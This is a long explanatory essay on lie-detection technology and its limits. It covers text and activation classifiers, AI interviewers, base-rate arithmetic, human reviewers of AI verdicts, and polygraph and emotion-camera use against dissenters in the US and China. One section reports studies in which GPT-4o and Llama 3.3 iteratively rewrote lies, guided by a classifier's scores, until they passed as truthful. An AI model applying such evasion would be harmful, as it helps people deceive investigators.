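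The rise from 74.8% to 87.4% is weaker evidence for baselining than it looks, because most of it probably comes from the easier task of picking the lie from a pair instead of judging a single statement. If scores for lies and truths follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier that is right about 75% of the time on single statements should pick the lie from a pair about 83% of the time, even if the two statements come from different people. The remaining 4 or 5 points could be luck, since there were only 159 pairs. Philosophy bear argues that the pairs resemble real cases in which investigators have earlier statements they know to be true or false. That is partly right, but investigators seldom know that exactly one of two statements is a lie.

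Philosophy bear calls the 94.3% provisional because the classifier may be able to infer some answers without detecting lies. Suppose a speaker likes Bob and dislikes Ann. Given that the unkind statement about Bob is a lie, a classifier that can match it to the kind statement about Bob can infer that the kind one is true. Philosophy bear tested whether the activations could be used to match statements about the same person and got 21 of 79 speakers right, slightly worse than guessing. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the test chose among three ways of pairing a speaker's four statements, and one of them pairs the two kind statements. If the activations mostly reflect tone, the test could choose that pairing even when they also contain information about who Bob is.

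A bigger limitation is that the pattern separating true kind statements from false ones was unrelated, or even slightly opposite, to the pattern separating true unkind statements from false ones. A sign of lying should look similar in both cases. Philosophy bear concludes that the method detects how the speaker really feels about the other person. It would not help with a question like "Where were you on Monday?", but it might help with one about someone's feelings towards an employer or a president.

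The classifier was right about 73 of 79 pairs by white speakers and 66 of 80 by black speakers. The difference could be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a serious bias. Philosophy bear expects that more data would improve the method, and published the experiment as a "fire alarm".

Other evidence for baselining is mixed. *A Personal Model of Trumpery* describes a classifier built for one person, Donald Trump, from fact-checked tweets. It was 74% accurate on tweets not used to build it, 5 percentage points better than general models from earlier research. But fact-checkers judge whether a tweet is correct, and a false tweet may be an honest mistake. The paper argues that the false tweets were worded too differently from the correct ones to be random mistakes. However, the wording would also differ if Trump was wrong more often about some topics than others.

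Human judges have gained little from baselines. In *A within-statement baseline comparison for detecting lies* (Verigin, Meijer and Vrij, 2021), 148 people judged part of a suspect's alibi. Telling half of them to compare it with the truthful parts did not make them more accurate. *Assessing the efficacy of baselining in deception detection* (2024) found no evidence that departures from a truthful baseline revealed lies. In *The impact of model statements on verbal differences between truth and lies* (Bogaard, Broers and Meijer, 2025), a baseline helped with written statements, but not in a second experiment with spoken ones.

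Familiarity also helps liars. *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?* explains that people can tailor a lie to what a friend already knows and watch the friend's face for signs of doubt. It suggests that familiarity probably helps the liar more than the listener, who seldom expects a lie. Software doesn't have that weakness, but it needs examples of the person's lies, and somebody has to confirm that they were lies.

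### AI interviewers

Withholding evidence until a suspect has committed to a story works well, but it takes a skilled interviewer for each suspect. A language model could use the whole case file and every earlier answer to choose its next question, and it could interview thousands of people at once.

AI systems can already do parts of this job. The AI interviewer in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) reads a person's ten answers, then asks three to five follow-up questions about anything unclear, inconsistent or emotionally charged, quoting the person's words. It was built to study personality, but an interrogator needs the same skill. In *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children*, children gave more detailed answers about a staged event in AI-led interviews than in human-led ones.

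The best evidence that this kind of questioning can expose lies comes from an experiment with human interviewers. In *Using large language model based AI suspects to train strategic use* (Li, Granhag and colleagues, 2026), 78 people with no police background each held a video interview with a mock suspect about explosives left in a backpack at a railway station. Half of the suspects lied. The interviewers had three pieces of evidence, including surveillance footage.

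Some interviewers learned to reveal each piece of evidence in stages. They might first tell the suspect that they had information placing him near a street, then give the exact address, and finally mention the footage. This gave a liar several chances to deny something the interviewer could prove. One group also practised on two AI suspects and received feedback.

| Training | Liars caught | Truthful suspects believed | Correct overall |
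|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 23% | 46% |
| Instructions | 77% | 46% | 62% |
| Instructions and practice with AI suspects | 77% | 100% | 88% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from interviewers accusing fewer truthful people. Liars questioned by the fully trained interviewers contradicted the evidence about 4.5 times on average, and truthful suspects 0.15 times. But each figure for liars or truthful suspects is based on only 13 people, and the advantage of AI practice over instructions alone was not statistically significant. The interviewers who practised also didn't use the staged technique more often than those who only had instructions, so it isn't clear why they judged better.

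Li and colleagues did not let the suspects stay silent or answer "no comment", because no interview technique would work on someone who did. A real suspect with a good lawyer might do either.

An AI interviewer could also create contradictions in honest accounts. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a crime, then asked them questions, five of which were misleading. They reported in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* that talking to a chatbot strengthened false memories. A truthful witness who picked up a false detail this way might later contradict the video and look like a liar. *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes* warns that language models also produce material that doesn't match the information they were given. An AI interviewer that misquoted a suspect's earlier answer could make a consistent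 account look contradictory.

Lies about opinions are harder to expose because there is no footage to contradict them. One technique is to ask someone to argue for the view they claim to hold, and then against it. People tend to have better arguments for what they really believe, so a liar may do suspiciously well at the second task. *Assessing lying about opinions* (2026) cites an experiment in which the technique worked better if people first heard someone argue eloquently about an unrelated topic. A chatbot could easily give a liar good arguments for the first task and weak ones for the second.

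### Checking statements against records

Checkable details are most useful when an investigator checks them. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) lists the kinds of detail that can be checked: activities with a named companion or witness, activities that a security camera may have filmed, and anything that involved a bank card, phone or computer.

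Detectives already check claims against other evidence, but they only have time to check a few. A language model could pick out every checkable claim in a long interview and compare it with months of messages, payments and location data. This could make lie detection much more accurate without any progress on cues to deception.

The main technical problem is that honest people contradict records too. They forget dates, lend their phones and misread clocks. Suppose software checks 200 claims by an honest person and the records wrongly contradict 1% of such claims. If the errors are independent, there is an 87% chance of at least one false contradiction. The software would have to judge which contradictions matter and whether they are likely to have an innocent explanation. A person would still have to check its reasoning.

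A government also can't reconstruct where someone was last March unless a phone company, bank or camera operator kept the data, so to be able to check anyone's story, it would need access to data about nearly everyone. A careful liar can also exploit the records, for example by leaving his phone at home while he commits a burglary so that the location data supports his false alibi.

### Better decoding of brain signals

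Current brain scans mostly detect mental effort or recognition, and simple countermeasures have defeated them in experiments. A much better decoder would have to identify what someone believes while they are saying something else. For example, it might detect that a suspect thinks the stolen ring is in a desk drawer while he denies knowing where it is. This method would not depend on him finding lying difficult.

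Brain decoding is the most speculative way to improve accuracy. Even a decoder that worked well on volunteers might need a lot of data from each new person, because brains differ, and an unwilling person could interfere by moving their head or thinking about something else. Brain decoding also doesn't seem to be part of the Pentagon's plan for a new polygraph, since Stanciuc does not list it among the plan's technologies.

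### One model trained on every kind of lie

Loconte and colleagues propose a general model of deception, which would give researchers a shared starting point to adapt to particular uses, such as insurance claims. A model trained only on hotel reviews can do well by learning about hotels. Training it to do well on hotel reviews, alibis and opinions in several languages makes it more likely to learn whatever they have in common.

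A large model could also just learn a separate giveaway for each collection. To check for this, researchers would have to test it on whole collections left out of training. They would also need new data, because more than half of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed reused existing datasets. Lies hidden in mostly true stories may be especially hard to detect. A word-count classifier that Philosophy bear trained on a collection of such lies was only 55% accurate.

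Lies may also have too little in common for a general detector to work. In the Miami experiment, even lies about liking someone and lies about disliking someone produced different patterns. But that result came from a simple classifier and a small model. A larger model might learn that the same words mean different things in different situations.

There is some reason to expect accuracy to rise. Philosophy bear's small model beat word counts by 7.5 points on single statements, and did far better on pairs of statements than a leading chatbot that was asked directly. An obvious next experiment is to train a classifier on the activations of a much larger model, using thousands of verified lies. A gain of several more points seems plausible, but there is no good evidence yet that such a classifier would reach 90% on a single statement about an unfamiliar topic.

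### How liars can adapt

The same language models can help people lie. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere gave GPT-4o false stories and asked it to make them look truthful to a classifier based on word counts. The prompt included the classifier's ten most important terms, such as "ago" and "recent", and its score for each story. The classifier's accuracy fell from 64% to 51%, which is no better than guessing. The accuracy of people who judged the stories by their level of detail also fell to chance when GPT-4o rewrote the lies to fool them.

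The rewritten stories fooled only their intended target. When GPT-4o rewrote stories to fool people, the classifier was still 63% accurate. A liar therefore benefits from knowing what kind of detector they will face.

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger classifier, which was 78% accurate before the attacks. The researchers selected stories it had judged correctly with high confidence. People and Llama 3.3, a free language model, could each rewrite a story up to ten times, and saw the classifier's verdict and confidence after each attempt.

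| Task | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie look truthful | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a truth look like a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

Llama needed 2.4 attempts on average to reach its best result with a lie, compared with 4.2 for people. Its failure at the opposite task suggests that it doesn't understand what makes a story look deceptive. Pfründer and colleagues think it makes general changes that happen to lead the classifier to rate a story as truthful. Such changes are enough for a liar who wants to fool the classifier.

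The classifier still tended to give truths higher scores than lies, with an area under the curve of 0.77, down from 0.86. One likely reason is that each attack stopped as soon as the verdict changed, so many of the lies may have only just passed. An investigator could set a stricter threshold, but a liar could then keep rewriting until the score was high enough.

These experiments used written statements, where getting help is easiest. Live interviews are also vulnerable if the person can consult a chatbot. *Chatbots in Disguise* (Singh, Garofalo and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers interviewing people about mental-health chatbots found that participants were using generative AI to deceive them. The participants talked confidently about using several expensive services and used psychological buzzwords.

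People who can't bring a phone into an interview can still rehearse their lies beforehand. Cash, Dianiska and Lane (2019), in *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*, found that practising a lie affected how well other people could detect it, as did whether the speaker described an action or denied it. A chatbot could make practice much more useful by playing the interrogator, pointing out contradictions and asking for details the police might ask about, such as a restaurant's furniture. Language models can already play the suspect, as Li and colleagues showed when they built AI suspects to train interviewers.

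### Unwilling and prepared subjects

A spy or an experienced criminal may refuse to cooperate. Interviews and text classifiers fail if the person says nothing, and a brain scanner requires the person to keep still. A government can punish silence, but it may then get only a short denial or a memorised statement.

Personal baselines need less cooperation, because investigators can build them from old emails and recordings. But investigators still need a new statement to compare with the baseline. If a chatbot wrote that statement, it may differ from the person's usual style whether or not it is true. Treating that difference as suspicious would also flag honest people who use a chatbot because they are nervous or writing in a second language.

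Keeping a classifier secret would make it harder to fool, since the most successful attacks relied on seeing its scores. But a liar might still be able to practise on a similar commercial product, and secrecy would stop innocent people from finding out why the classifier had flagged them.

Records are the most promising option against someone who is unwilling and prepared. A suspect can rehearse an alibi and leave his phone at home, but he can't control every camera he passes or every message his friends send. Records are much less useful for finding out what someone believes. Camera footage can't show whether a citizen secretly opposes the government, although years of private messages might.

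## How accurate must a lie detector be to be useful?

Lie detectors make many mistakes, and how many are acceptable depends on who is being tested and how the results will be used. A test that helps police question a few suspects can be nearly worthless for screening a whole workforce, and a result too weak to justify firing someone may still justify checking their travel records.

### Ten liars among 10,000 people

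Suppose a government tests 10,000 people, ten of whom are lying. Its detector has 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity, which is close to the average accuracy of text classifiers. The detector will flag 7 or 8 of the liars and about 2,498 honest people, so only 0.3% of the people it flags will be lying. The table shows how this percentage changes with better detectors.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Liars flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flagged people who are lying |
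|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 7.5 | 2,498 | 0.3% |
| 90% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

No lie detector has come close to 99% accuracy on unfamiliar people and topics. If one person in a thousand were lying, even a detector that accurate would flag about ten honest people for every liar it caught.

The calculation is easier with odds. Before the test, the odds that a given person is lying are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio:

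likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

For the 75% detector, the ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3, so a flag raises the odds to 3 to 999. For the 99% detector, the ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99, so a flag raises the odds to 99 to 999, a probability of about 9%.

The National Research Council made a similar calculation in 2003 for an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that included ten spies. It assumed a test with an area under the curve of 0.90, which is more accurate than it expected polygraphs to be in practice. It also applied the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty.

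| Threshold set to catch | Spies caught | Loyal employees flagged | Spies among flagged employees | Guilty people among flagged suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of liars | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 83% |
| 50% of liars | 5 of 10 | 340 | 1.4% | 94% |
| 20% of liars | 2 of 10 | 39 | 4.9% | 98% |

With the first threshold, the agency has to investigate 1,606 people to find eight of the ten spies. With the last, it has to investigate only 41 people, and the test classifies about 99.5% of the workforce correctly, but eight of the ten spies pass.

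Passing such a test is weak evidence of loyalty. With the last threshold, an employee who passes has an 8 in 9,959 chance of being a spy, compared with 10 in 10,000 before the test. Yet the National Research Council found a widespread belief among US counterintelligence officials that anyone who passes is "cleared". It estimated that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, would probably have done considerable damage before a polygraph caught him, even if he had taken three tests in 15 years.

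Choosing whom to test can matter more than improving the detector. The National Research Council calculated how many innocent people a test flags for each liar it catches, with the threshold set to catch 80% of liars. If one person in 1,000 is lying, raising the test's accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve, from 0.60 to 0.90 cuts the number of innocent people flagged per liar caught from 741 to 208. Using the better test on a group in which one person in 100 is lying cuts that number to 21. If one in ten is lying, it falls to about 2.

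The council's example of a more promising group to test was the hundreds of people US forces captured in Afghanistan in late 2001. A sizable proportion may have belonged to al-Qaeda, and interrogators could ask about details of training camps that few outsiders would know. The US Department of Energy also narrowed its testing in 2006, when it stopped giving employees screening polygraphs without a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

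### When to act on a flag

A 5% chance that someone is a spy is too low to imprison them but may be high enough to investigate them. A simple rule shows where to draw the line. Let *B* be the benefit of acting against a liar, compared with leaving them alone, and let *C* be the harm of acting against an honest person. If the probability that this person is lying is *p*, acting has an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worthwhile if:

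pB > (1 − p)C

Rearranging gives:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If *B* and *C* are equal, the probability of lying has to exceed 50%. If punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go, it has to exceed 91%. If the action is a background check, and its harm is a thousandth of the benefit of catching a spy, 0.1% is enough.

Combining this rule with the odds calculation shows how accurate a detector has to be before anyone should act on its flag alone:

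likelihood ratio > (honest people ÷ liars) × (C ÷ B)

The table applies this to some imaginary decisions, assuming that the detector's sensitivity and specificity are equal.

| Decision | Share of people lying | C ÷ B | Likelihood ratio needed | Sensitivity and specificity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punish a criminal suspect | 1 in 2 | 10 | 10 | 91% |
| Dismiss an employee as a spy | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 999 | 99.9% |
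| Imprison an employee as a spy | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 9,990 | 99.99% |
| Check an employee's background | 1 in 1,000 | 1/200 | 5 | 83% |

Only the last of these is within reach of a good polygraph test, and polygraphs are probably less accurate in screening.

A useful test also has to change what somebody does. Suppose half of a group of suspects are guilty and police use the 75% detector. A flag raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 75%, and a pass lowers it to 25%. If the police investigate anyone with at least a 10% chance of being guilty, they will investigate every suspect whatever the test shows. If they need 90% to bring charges, they won't charge anyone based on the test. The detector can affect only decisions with a threshold between 25% and 75%.

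The National Research Council advised against basing polygraph policy on a numerical cost-benefit analysis, because many of the quantities are hard to estimate and reasonable people disagree about, for example, how much staff morale matters compared with a slightly better chance of catching a spy. These are good reasons to distrust a precise threshold. But an agency that dismisses people on a 5% chance of guilt is acting as if catching one spy were worth at least 19 wrongful dismissals, whether or not it has done the calculation. If the agency writes down *B* and *C*, other people can at least dispute its values.

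An inaccurate test may still deter people. The National Research Council compares it to a window sticker that falsely warns burglars of an alarm. The council heard that Soviet handlers told John Walker, a US Navy officer who pleaded guilty to spying in 1985, to refuse promotion to any post that required a polygraph test. The test kept Walker out of certain jobs but did not stop him from spying, though the story is often taken as evidence of deterrence. Fear of a false accusation can also drive away honest applicants. The council found no direct research on how much polygraph testing deters anyone.

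### Who sets the cost of a mistake

The same evidence can justify opposite decisions, depending on whose losses count. Suppose an employee has a 5% chance of being a spy, and catching a spy is worth 100 units. If the agency counts only the cost of hiring a replacement, say 2 units, it should dismiss anyone whose chance of being a spy is above 2 ÷ 102, or about 2%, which includes this employee. If it also counts 50 units for the employee's lost career and reputation, the threshold rises to 52 ÷ 152, or about 34%, and it should keep the employee.

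The council notes that wrongly rejecting a job applicant usually does less harm than wrongly accusing a trained scientist with rare skills and knowledge. It concludes that setting the threshold to flag more people makes sense when false positives do little harm. That follows from the rule, but rejected applicants may consider the mistake much more harmful than the employer does. Officials may also worry more about missing a spy, which could end their own careers, than about accusing an innocent colleague.

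A regime that loses little by punishing loyal citizens has a *C* close to zero, so even a detector barely better than guessing can be useful to it.

Even an investigation can do serious harm. The council cites an official review of FBI security, which found that the CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers involved were in effect suspended, some for years, with a "devastating effect on morale". So even if a weak detector only triggers further checks, whether its use is defensible depends partly on how long those checks take and what happens to people in the meantime.

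### Testing the same person again

If one flag is weak evidence, the obvious remedy is to repeat the test. This would work well if each result were independent, meaning that an error on one test made an error on the next no more likely. Each flag from the 75% detector would then triple the odds. Starting from 1 to 999, seven flags in a row would raise the probability of lying to about 69%. (Only 13% of liars would be flagged all seven times, so a sensible agency would weigh flags against passes instead of requiring a perfect run.)

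But many errors will recur when the test is repeated, because their causes persist. An honest person who sweats when accused of spying will probably sweat again next week. Suppose 20% of honest people always fail for such reasons, and random failures among the rest bring the overall false positive rate to 25%. Of the 9,990 honest people, these 1,998 will fail every time, however often the agency repeats the test. Even if all ten liars also fail every time, they will be no more than 0.5% of the people who do.

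Repeating a test is even less useful with some software. A classifier that always gives the same transcript the same score provides no new information on the second run. A chatbot's answers may vary, but averaging a hundred of them removes only the random variation and leaves any bias, such as one against people who write in a second language.

The same problem affects human examiners. The council explains that averaging several examiners' opinions can improve accuracy if they judge the charts separately. If they see one another's verdicts first, they will agree more often, which makes the test look more reliable, but their combined judgment will probably be less accurate.

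A second test helps most if it makes mistakes for different reasons than the first. As the National Research Council explains, flagging only people who fail both tests reduces false positives but misses more liars. If two 75% detectors make independent errors, both will flag 6% of honest people and 56% of liars. The errors of a polygraph and a check of bank records might be nearly independent, because nervousness doesn't affect bank records. Testing several members of one group can also add information, since one person's nerves need not affect another's test.

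### What people do with an AI verdict

All of this assumes that people use a detector sensibly. To find out how they behave in practice, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, collected true and false statements about people's weekend plans and trained a classifier on them. It was right 67% of the time, correctly identifying 81% of the lies but only 53% of the true statements.

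The researchers then asked 2,040 other people to judge one statement each. These judges knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. They earned 50p for a correct answer. Some never heard about the classifier, some saw its verdict automatically, and others could buy it for 5p. In one group, the researchers refunded the 5p and withheld the verdict.

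| Judges | Accused the writer of lying | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Had no classifier | 19% | 46% |
| Saw the verdict automatically | 30% | 56% |
| Could buy the verdict but didn't | 20% | 47% |
| Asked for the verdict but didn't get it | 28% | 49% |
| Bought the verdict and saw it | 58% | 58% |

Only 31% of the people who could buy the classifier's verdict did so, but 58% of those buyers accused the writer of lying, compared with 19% of people without the classifier. Part of that difference may be because suspicious people are more likely to ask for the verdict. The fairest comparison is therefore with people who asked for the verdict but didn't receive it. Of those, 28% made an accusation, so receiving the verdict roughly doubled the rate.

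Buyers usually followed the classifier's predictions. They accused 85% of the writers it flagged and 6% of those it didn't flag. This is worrying because the classifier flagged almost half of the true statements. If one statement in ten had been a lie, about 84% of the writers it flagged would have been honest.

An earlier version of the experiment gives a rough idea of the classifier's benefits and harms. In its *Sample Project*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that false accusations rose by 18 percentage points among people who used the classifier, and the chance that a lie went undetected fell by 36 percentage points. If these figures are shares of honest and lying writers respectively, and half of the writers lie, the classifier does more good than harm as long as a false accusation is less than twice as bad as a missed lie. If one writer in ten lies, it does more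 good than harm only if a false accusation is less than about a quarter as bad as a missed lie.

In other experiments, people made the opposite mistake and rejected a machine's correct accusations. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, trained a classifier on statements about people's plans for the coming week. They showed judges its score on a 100-point slider from truthful to deceptive. Some judges could move the slider anywhere, and others by at most 10 points.

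| | Lies caught | Truths passed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 76% | 60% | 69% |
| People alone | 24% | 78% | 50% |
| People free to override the classifier | 25% | 76% | 51% |
| People limited to 10 points | 60% | 74% | 67% |

People who could override the classifier did almost exactly as badly as people who hadn't seen its score. They agreed with its verdict only 47% of the time, the same rate as people judging alone. Letting people override it didn't clearly help with borderline cases either. On the 180 statements the classifier was least sure about, it was right 62% of the time, compared with 55% for people who could override it.

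One possible explanation is that people have no reason to trust a machine whose accuracy they don't know. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 373 people and a made-up AI. The researchers told some participants that the AI was 54% accurate and others 89%, and made its verdicts right about that often. Each participant read ten accounts of events such as car accidents and operations, saw the AI's verdict and its confidence, and then gave their own answer on the same scale.

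People followed the more accurate AI more closely, but they were still reluctant to agree when it judged a statement deceptive. Across both groups, participants' answers to those statements were on average 19 points closer to "truthful" than the AI's on a 100-point scale. When the AI judged a statement truthful, their answers were on average 5 points closer to "deceptive" than the AI's. Participants' answers differed more from the AI's when it was more confident that a statement was deceptive.

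Some of that last pattern comes from how the researchers measured resistance. They subtracted the AI's score from the participant's, so anyone who ignored the AI and answered near the middle would seem to resist a confident verdict more than an uncertain one.

The loss of accuracy doesn't have this problem. The more accurate AI had an area under the curve of 0.90 on its own, but people who saw its verdicts scored only 0.76. With the less accurate AI, people scored 0.57 and the AI 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. The study later appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Setionago (2026), in *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors because they don’t want to accuse*, mistakenly reports the 0.76 and 0.90 as detection rates of 76% and 90%.

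Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to follow its verdicts less. They were not paid for accuracy, and nothing happened to the people they accused. Kleinberg and Verschuere paid judges for correct answers, but the judges still ignored the classifier.

### Why some people obey and others ignore it

These results are more consistent than they first seem. In the two experiments where people resisted, everyone received the verdict whether or not they wanted it. The judges who saw it automatically in the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues are the closest comparison, and they also resisted. They accepted 87% of the detector's "truthful" verdicts but only 40% of its accusations.

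Those judges were probably a mixture of people who would have asked for the verdict, who tend to follow it, and people who would not have asked, who mostly ignore it and go on believing what they read. Suppose 30% were in the first group and made accusations 60% of the time, while the other 70% made accusations 20% of the time, as people do without a classifier. The overall rate would be 32%, close to the 30% that the researchers observed.

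Police forces and security agencies that buy a lie detector resemble the first group because they have chosen to consult it. Their staff may also face more blame for missing a liar than for accusing someone honest. They may therefore be more likely to accept its false accusations than to reject its correct ones. This is a guess, since no experiment described here tested it on officers with real cases, but evidence from another profession supports it. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which experts were more likely to accept a wrongly harsh decision if they thought it came from an AI rather than a person.

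Confidence scores may not solve the problem. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that, in tasks other than lie detection, low or badly calibrated confidence led people to reject even accurate advice. If investigators react the same way, a developer could win their trust by making a lie detector report more confidence than its accuracy justifies.

### Can a human reviewer prevent false accusations?

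Companies and governments often promise that a person will make the final decision. If that person tends to accept the machine's result, this gives an honest suspect little protection. A sceptical reviewer reduces the number of false accusations but can also make the remaining accusations less trustworthy.

Kleinberg and Verschuere's classifier, used on its own, flagged 76% of lies and 40% of truths, a likelihood ratio of 1.9. After people had overridden it, the figures were 25% and 24%, a ratio of about 1.04, so an accusation that remained after human review was almost no evidence of a lie.

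Raising the classifier's threshold is a better way to reduce false accusations than relying on the reviewers. The reviewers passed 76% of truths and caught 25% of lies. If the scores follow bell curves, a threshold that passed as many truths would have caught about 60% of lies. The judges who could move the score by only 10 points achieved much the same result.

Reviewers fail at this because they have only the same words the classifier is given, and they classify them less accurately. They can help if they have information the classifier lacks. Kleinberg and Verschuere had hoped that people would notice implausible claims, such as a visitor's plan to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, which the Underground doesn't serve. But most of the statements described private plans that strangers couldn't check. A reviewer who could look up a booking or phone a witness would have a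 much better chance of clearing an honest person.

It would also help if reviewers wrote down their own conclusions from the other evidence before seeing the machine's result. This would keep obedient reviewers from copying it, and the agency could count how often the reviewers and the machine were each right.

But real investigations are expensive and don't always settle the matter. Doctors can follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one, such as a biopsy, but the National Research Council found no such follow-up test for the polygraph. At the Department of Energy, further investigation almost always cleared people who had failed the polygraph, unless they had admitted something during the test. If each investigation took one person a week, investigating the 1,606 employees flagged in the council's example would take about 35 years of work. Eight of those employees would be spies,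 and the investigators might still fail to identify them.

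## How have states used lie detection against dissenters?

A government that wants to punish its critics may not care much about false accusations. The best-documented cases come from the United States, where security agencies have used polygraphs for almost 80 years to look for communists, gay employees and, recently, people who talk to journalists. There is much less evidence from China, but it concerns newer technology.

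### Loyalty tests in the Cold War

In July 1950, during a Senate investigation of gay people in government jobs, Senator Margaret Chase Smith asked the US Surgeon General whether any "quick test like an x-ray" could reveal that someone was gay. He said it took a long interview (Adkins 2016, *These People Are Frightened to Death*). Officials argued that enemy agents could blackmail gay employees into giving up secrets. The historian David K. Johnson said in an interview for University of Chicago Press' *The Lavender Scare* that the senators found no American case of such blackmail. The senators' report still told every agency to remove gay staff, and Johnson estimates that at least several thousand people lost their jobs.

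In late 1947 the CIA hired a former army interrogator to design a polygraph examination that covered communism, homosexuality, drinking, drugs and crime, as well as leaks and foreign contacts. Sullivan (2017), in *CIA and the Polygraph*, reports that more than 100 employees lost their security clearances in the first year because of what the tests revealed. The tests were voluntary, and volunteers soon became scarce. The agency later extended the tests to job applicants.

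Sullivan was a CIA polygraph examiner from 1968 to 1999 and still believes that a properly conducted test works, so he has little reason to exaggerate the harm it did. But some of his figures are second-hand. At his job interview in 1968, the head of the polygraph division told him that the agency rejected 8% of the applicants it tested, that 92% of those rejections resulted from information obtained during the test, and that nobody had lost a job or a clearance without admitting something disqualifying. If so, about 7% of applicants were rejected because of what they admitted during the test, whatever their charts showed.

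Sullivan also knew of seven employees who faced a test over a specific allegation, which in four cases was homosexuality. Five confessed, the test cleared one, and one refused to take it and received a medical retirement. Two of those who took the test killed themselves.

Some of these people would have been no safer with a perfect lie detector, because telling the truth could get them fired. *Homosexual Investigations* (Hough, 2022), a student paper that draws on declassified CIA files and press reports, describes a man who told a CIA examiner, apparently truthfully, about four sexual experiences he had at age 13. The results reached the Federal Aviation Agency, where he later worked, and it fired him over them in 1960. It rehired him in 1964 with $26,000 in back pay.

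The Civil Service Commission dropped its ban on gay employees in 1975, but the CIA still treated homosexuality as a concern in polygraph tests in the 1980s. MuckRock's *Well into the '80s, the CIA was still using polygraphs* reproduces a 1985 agency document instructing examiners to send people who revealed "homosexual fantasies" to a psychiatrist. In an interview with Scripps News, the former CIA officer Tracey Ballard recalled a 1988 polygraph in which her sexuality came up.

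Nobody knows how many of these admissions the agencies would have obtained without polygraphs. According to a Seattle Opera blog post (2026), a weak source for this, the State Department trained its "morals" investigators to use polygraphs, and they claimed that 80% of their interrogations of gay employees ended in a confession. ADST's *The Lavender Scare* (2015) collects diplomats' recollections of the same purge, but none of the former officials who describe it mentions a polygraph. One security officer explains that investigators gathered evidence, confronted the employee with it and expected a resignation. A diplomat in his mid-forties lost his career after admitting, under tough questioning, to an incident from when he was about 21.

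The polygraph did worse against actual spies. The historian John Baesler writes in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Lie Detector Tests Can’t Be Trusted* that it never caught a major communist spy. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow. The polygraph helped to catch some less important spies, including a CIA employee who, after five days of testing and interrogation, confessed in 1985 to spying for Ghana.

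### Cameras and loyalty scores in China

In 2021, a software engineer told the BBC that he had installed emotion-recognition cameras in police stations in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained an estimated one million or more people, mostly Uyghurs (republished by RNZ as *AI emotion-detection software tested on Uyghurs*, 2021). He said the system was similar to a lie detector but far more advanced. According to him, police locked a detainee's wrists and ankles into a metal chair and placed the camera three metres away, and software then analysed tiny changes in facial expression and skin pores. He said it showed the results as a pie chart, with a red segment for a negative or anxious state of mind.

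The evidence comes from one anonymous man, who did not name his employer, and five photographs of detainees on whom he said police had tested the system. The Chinese embassy in London did not answer questions about the software and said that all ethnic groups' rights were guaranteed. The man's account is worth taking seriously as evidence that police tested the system, but it doesn't show how many police stations used the cameras or whether anyone went to prison because of them.

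Other reports describe similar technology but add little detail. IPVM, a research group that studies video surveillance, told the Uyghur Tribunal in London that Chinese authorities develop and use emotion-detection cameras and "smart" restraint chairs. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, published in 2026, reports that some provinces are testing cameras that continuously analyse prisoners' expressions, stress and mood. None of these accounts includes an accuracy figure. Sophie Richardson of Human Rights Watch told the BBC that people under such pressure are understandably nervous, and that the system treats their nervousness as a sign of guilt. The polygraph has long had the same problem, and a shackled detainee has more reason to be nervous than most people who take a polygraph test.

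The other well-known Chinese case is a loyalty test. Around 1 July 2022, the anniversary of the Communist Party's founding, a state research institute in Hefei posted a video of a man reading Party material at a kiosk while software monitored his reactions. The institute deleted the post after a public outcry. According to an archived summary quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty*, the device combined facial expressions, EEG readings and skin conductivity to measure how well people concentrated on political education, accepted it and mastered it. The institute also claimed to measure how much they "feel grateful" to the Party and follow its lead.

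Asia Financial's *China Taps AI to Gauge ‘Loyalty’ of Party Members*, citing The Times, reports that researchers had tried the system on 43 Party members from the institute's own team. The institute announced the device, but there is no good evidence that the Party ever used it beyond this trial. *China Boasts of 'Mind-reading' Artificial Intelligence that Supports 'AI-tocracy'* (Huang, 2022) mentions a Chinese newspaper's report that a Party school in Sichuan had developed a similar system, Smart Red Cloud, as early as 2017.

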